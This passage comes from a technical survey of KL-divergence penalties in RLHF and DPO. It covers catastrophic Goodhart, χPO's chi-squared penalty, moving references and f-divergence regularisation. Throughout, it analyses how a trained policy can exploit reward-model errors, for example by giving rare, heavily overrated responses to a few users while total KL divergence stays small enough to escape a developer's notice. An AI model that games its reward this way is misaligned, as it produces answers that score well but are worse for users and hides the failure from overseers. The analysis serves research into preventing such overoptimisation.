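| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁴³ | Almost 100% | 0.86 |

At β = 0.1, a method that never finds the best answer has a regret of only 0.002 points per round, because the penalty already removes most of what the answer could contribute. Below about β = 1/log(1,000,000), or 0.07, the answer is worth finding, but ordinary sampling still needs about a million tries to find it.

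Wu and colleagues' simulations, which use six possible responses, stay well above the switch. At β = 1, greedy sampling has slightly higher regret than optimistic methods. Further runs of greedy sampling alone go down to β = 1/3, which limits the ratio to 20. These are reasonable checks of the theorem, but they can't show whether a language model trained with a weak penalty could do without deliberate exploration.

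### A small average can hide a large failure

The KL divergence is an average over the policy's responses, so a failure that few users see adds little to it. Moving a share α of the probability to a response with reference probability q costs approximately

α · log(α/q)

A response may have probability q = e⁻⁵⁰⁰ under the reference model, such as a 200-token text in which each token had about an 8% chance. Giving this response to 1% of users adds 0.01 × (500 − 4.6), or about 5 nats, to the policy's KL divergence, even though the policy then gives it about 10²¹⁵ times as often as the reference model does. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, but it only returns responses sampled from the reference model.

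Less unusual failures require even less KL divergence. The advice to have a couple of drinks before going on stage appeared in 0.1% of the initial policy's answers. A policy that gives this advice half the time, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of only 2.8 nats from the initial policy.

A developer who watches only the total divergence could therefore miss both failures. A penalty gives more protection than a cap on the total, as long as scores stay within a limited range. At β = 0.05, giving the e⁻⁵⁰⁰ text to 1% of users increases the penalized reward only if the text scores about 25 points above the usual answers. A cap of 10 nats would allow the same policy regardless of the text's score.

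Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, looked for a real exploit of this kind. They searched for 133-token texts that Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, would score highly. A Llama chat model would write the best one with probability about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Using it for 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. Picking the best of more than a million ordinary responses would add about as much divergence and, by their estimate, raise the score far more. Their search therefore found no low-divergence exploit of this reward model.

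### When rare scores are enormous

Kwa and colleagues also consider what would happen if some rare responses had extremely high scores. They write the score as the true reward plus an error. The result depends on how quickly high scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct).

With heavy-tailed scores, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. One can build such a policy by choosing a threshold t and raising the chance of scoring above it to 10/t, which adds at least 10 points to the average. The table shows this calculation for a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, and a light tail, where it is e⁻ᵗ.

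| Threshold t | Share of responses moved above it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, the KL divergence needed for a high score stays near 10 nats because scores become proportionally rarer as they get more extreme. Extreme scores are not rare enough with the heavy tail, so the divergence needed falls to almost zero. If true rewards are light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence can't have a much better average true reward than the reference model, so its high score comes almost entirely from error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

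The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed β would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, perhaps with some real improvement. They are more worried about developers who adjust β to hold the divergence at a target. Once the average score is high, making rare exploits more extreme may raise it more than improving ordinary answers would, for the same divergence.

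They also prove that weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed but has no upper limit.

The scores of actual reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues used Starling to score 16,000 responses from the Llama chat model, and the scores were approximately normal. A smaller reward model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were also approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify.

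But then the reassuring theorem would predict no overoptimization, and Gao and colleagues observed plenty. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails. In one of their examples, the reward model is right on average for answers of every quality, but its errors are confined to mediocre answers. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers, however light the tails are. A reward model that is least accurate on unfamiliar text has the same problem, so the light tails they measured provide little reassurance. In Gao and colleagues' test, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, which also suggests that the penalty corrects little by itself.

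Limiting scores to a fixed range would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, and the analysis of greedy sampling assumes such a range. The limit is harmless if no answer is worth more than the maximum. Otherwise it misstates the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that disregards very large gains and losses. The limit would also make a rare, exceptionally good answer hard to tell apart from merely good ones.

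### Penalizing the ratio itself

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it charges for the logarithm of the probability ratio. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which charges for the ratio itself. Apart from constants, this is

C = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

C is the coverage measure from PEPO's guarantee, calculated here for comparisons drawn from the reference model. A policy that gives the advice about drinks half the time has a C of about 250. The policy that gives 1% of users the text with probability e⁻⁵⁰⁰ under the reference model has a C of about 10²¹³, although its KL divergence is only 5 nats.

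C matters because it limits how much worse the reward model can be on the policy's responses than on the reference model's. If e(y) is the error on a response, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

E_π|e(y)| ≤ √(C · E_ref[e(y)²])

Suppose the typical (root-mean-square) error on the reference model's responses is 0.1 points. A policy with C = 13 then has an average error of at most 0.36 points, and one with C = 100 has an average error of at most 1 point. Penalizing C is therefore a form of pessimism that doesn't require an ensemble or any other estimate of uncertainty. The KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee.

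Their method, χPO, changes one function in DPO. Where DPO uses β · log z, with z as the ratio π/π_ref, χPO uses

β · (z + log z)

It also clips large differences between the two responses in a comparison. The logarithm is still needed because a pure chi-squared penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the formula that recovers rewards from the policy. At the optimum, the added z limits the ratio to 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the rewards. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is 21 instead of 485 million.

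A simple example from the paper shows the benefit. The reference model gives a decent answer, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers each have a probability of 1 in 2,000. One has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but no comparison includes either, and the reward model gets them the wrong way round. All other answers have a reward of 0. The optimal policies for this mistaken reward model are:

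| Penalty | β | Decent answer | Overrated rare answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL | 0.03 | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |
| KL | 0.145 | 94% | 3% |
| KL and chi-squared | 0.03 | 99% | 0.8% |

A developer who happened to choose β = 0.145 would do fairly well with KL alone, so Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate example to prove that DPO can fail at every β. But the right β depends on errors the developer doesn't know about, and χPO is much less sensitive to the choice of β.

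χPO's guarantee, like PEPO's, depends only on the C of the target policy. The guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a bounded range of implicit rewards and a model that can represent the optimal policy. The error bound still contains a factor of exp(2R). If preferences don't come from a single reward, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer such a guarantee, however many comparisons it uses.

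Wu and colleagues also prove that greedy training on a fixed set of comparisons needs no pessimism. This is compatible with the case for χPO because the two groups have different goals. Wu and colleagues' guarantee is for the KL-penalized objective at a fixed β. Huang and colleagues want a high reward without subtracting the penalty, which requires β to shrink as data accumulates, and the factor of exp(2/β) then grows exponentially in 1/β.

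The experiment tested χPO on summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the table gives average win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
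| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference between the best χPO and DPO results is within the noise, so the comparison is evidence that χPO is more robust, not that it produces better summaries. χPO also got worse with four passes at the larger β. Its penalty is stronger than DPO's at any given β, which kept its policies closer to the reference model. DPO might also have held up for more passes with a β above 0.05, but the comparison didn't test that.

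This robustness comes with less exploration. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty alone produced the good rare response 36% of the time once labels had revealed its reward. Under χPO's penalty at the same β, that falls to 3.7%.

Reducing β to 0.01 brings it back to 37%, but a one-in-a-million answer still couldn't exceed about 0.01% of responses, compared with 2.2% under KL at β = 0.1. So χPO can be tuned to let moderately rare answers become common while keeping extremely rare ones rare, including any that labelers have already approved.

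### Moving the reference

A developer can avoid a permanent limit by measuring each round's penalty from the latest policy instead of the original model. The changes then multiply. After k rounds with reward estimates r₁ to r_k, the optimal policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp((r₁ + … + r_k)/β)

If the reward estimates don't change, k rounds at β have the same effect as one round at β/k. At β = 0.1, the probability of the one-in-a-million answer rises to 2.2% after one round and 99.8% after two. Under χPO's penalty at β = 0.05, the answer's probability could grow about 18-fold per round, reaching roughly 10% after four rounds.

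Unlike a smaller β, a moving reference lets the developer collect new labels between rounds. When the answer makes up 2.2% of responses, it appears in about 4% of random pairs, so labelers can judge it before it dominates the responses. Without new labels, a moving reference only delays the damage that a weak penalty would do immediately.

A moving reference also preserves old mistakes. Suppose the reward model first scores the unusual answer one point too high, and labels then show that it is no better than the usual ones. Retraining with a fixed reference returns the answer's probability to one in a million, but with a moving reference it stays at 2.2%, because the new reference already includes the mistake. One round would undo the increase only if the answer scored a full point below the usual ones.

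The experimental evidence is thin. Ackermann and colleagues got better results on summaries when they moved the reference policy, but only in single runs, and some of the gain may have come from letting the trained policy move further from its starting point. Dropping the reference altogether is riskier, judging by the runs in which Çağatan and Akgün replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus.

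Huang and colleagues use both kinds of reference in a version of χPO for general preferences. A penalty measured from the fixed reference limits the total ratio to about 1 + 1/β, and a second penalty, measured from the previous policy, keeps each step small. The method learns from a fixed set of comparisons, but its reward is the predicted chance of beating the current policy, so the reward changes every round. If used for exploration, this design would slow the policy's changes and leave the overall limit on rare answers in place.

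### Other penalties and simpler sampling

The effect of an exploration bonus depends on the penalty. Li and colleagues found that the textbook bonus pulls the trained model toward the reference model. The same pull occurs under a chi-squared penalty, so a developer who switched to chi-squared for protection and kept this bonus would get less exploration than with no bonus.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* studies such penalties as one family. Each penalty is the average of a function f(z) over the reference model's responses, where z is again the probability ratio. The paper's regret bounds depend on how strongly a policy reacts to errors in the reward. The table gives this sensitivity as the relative change in a response's probability per unit change in r/β, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

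| Penalty | f(z) | Sensitivity | Sensitivity at z = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL | z log z | 1 | 1 |
| KL and chi-squared | z log z + (z − 1)² | 1/(1 + 2z) | 0.05 |
| KL and forward KL | z log z − log z | z/(1 + z) | 0.9 |
| Forward KL | −log z | z | 10 |

Under KL, a reward error of a given size has the same relative effect on every response's probability. With chi-squared added, the effect is about a twentieth as large for a response that is already ten times as common as in the reference model. Under forward KL, the effect on that response is ten times as large, so the same error has a greater relative effect as an overrated response becomes more common. The table omits pure chi-squared because the analysis, like χPO, requires a penalty that keeps every probability above zero.

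The paper's optimistic algorithm chooses pairs as Li and Yan recommend, with one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy. Its regret also grows as log T, but with a factor of 1/β times the largest sensitivity instead of greedy sampling's exponential factor. Under KL at β = 0.01, the factor is 100 instead of exp(200). This is a strong theoretical argument for deliberate exploration under weak penalties, but the algorithm is difficult to use in practice because computing its uncertainty bonus requires solving a hard optimization problem in every round.

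A simpler algorithm in the same paper doesn't estimate uncertainty. It samples responses in proportion to the reference probability times z times the sensitivity, which favors responses whose probability would change most if their reward estimate were wrong. A little over half the time, it skews one of the two draws toward high-scoring responses and the other toward low-scoring ones, in case the current estimates are far off.

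Under KL the sensitivity is always 1, so the untilted samples come from the current policy, as in ordinary online RLHF. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the tilts change relative probabilities by at most a factor of e. An answer that both the policy and the reference model give once in a million samples would stay about that rare. The guarantee that the shortfall shrinks as 1/T applies only after enough comparisons to bring the reward estimate close to the truth, and it does not limit how long it takes to first discover such an answer.

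In simulations with ten possible responses, the simpler algorithm did best, and greedy sampling was competitive with both algorithms. Adding chi-squared or forward KL to the KL penalty gave smaller shortfalls than KL alone. But the simulations measure each shortfall against the optimum for its own penalty, so a smaller shortfall doesn't mean better answers. With only ten responses, none is likely to stay undiscovered for long.
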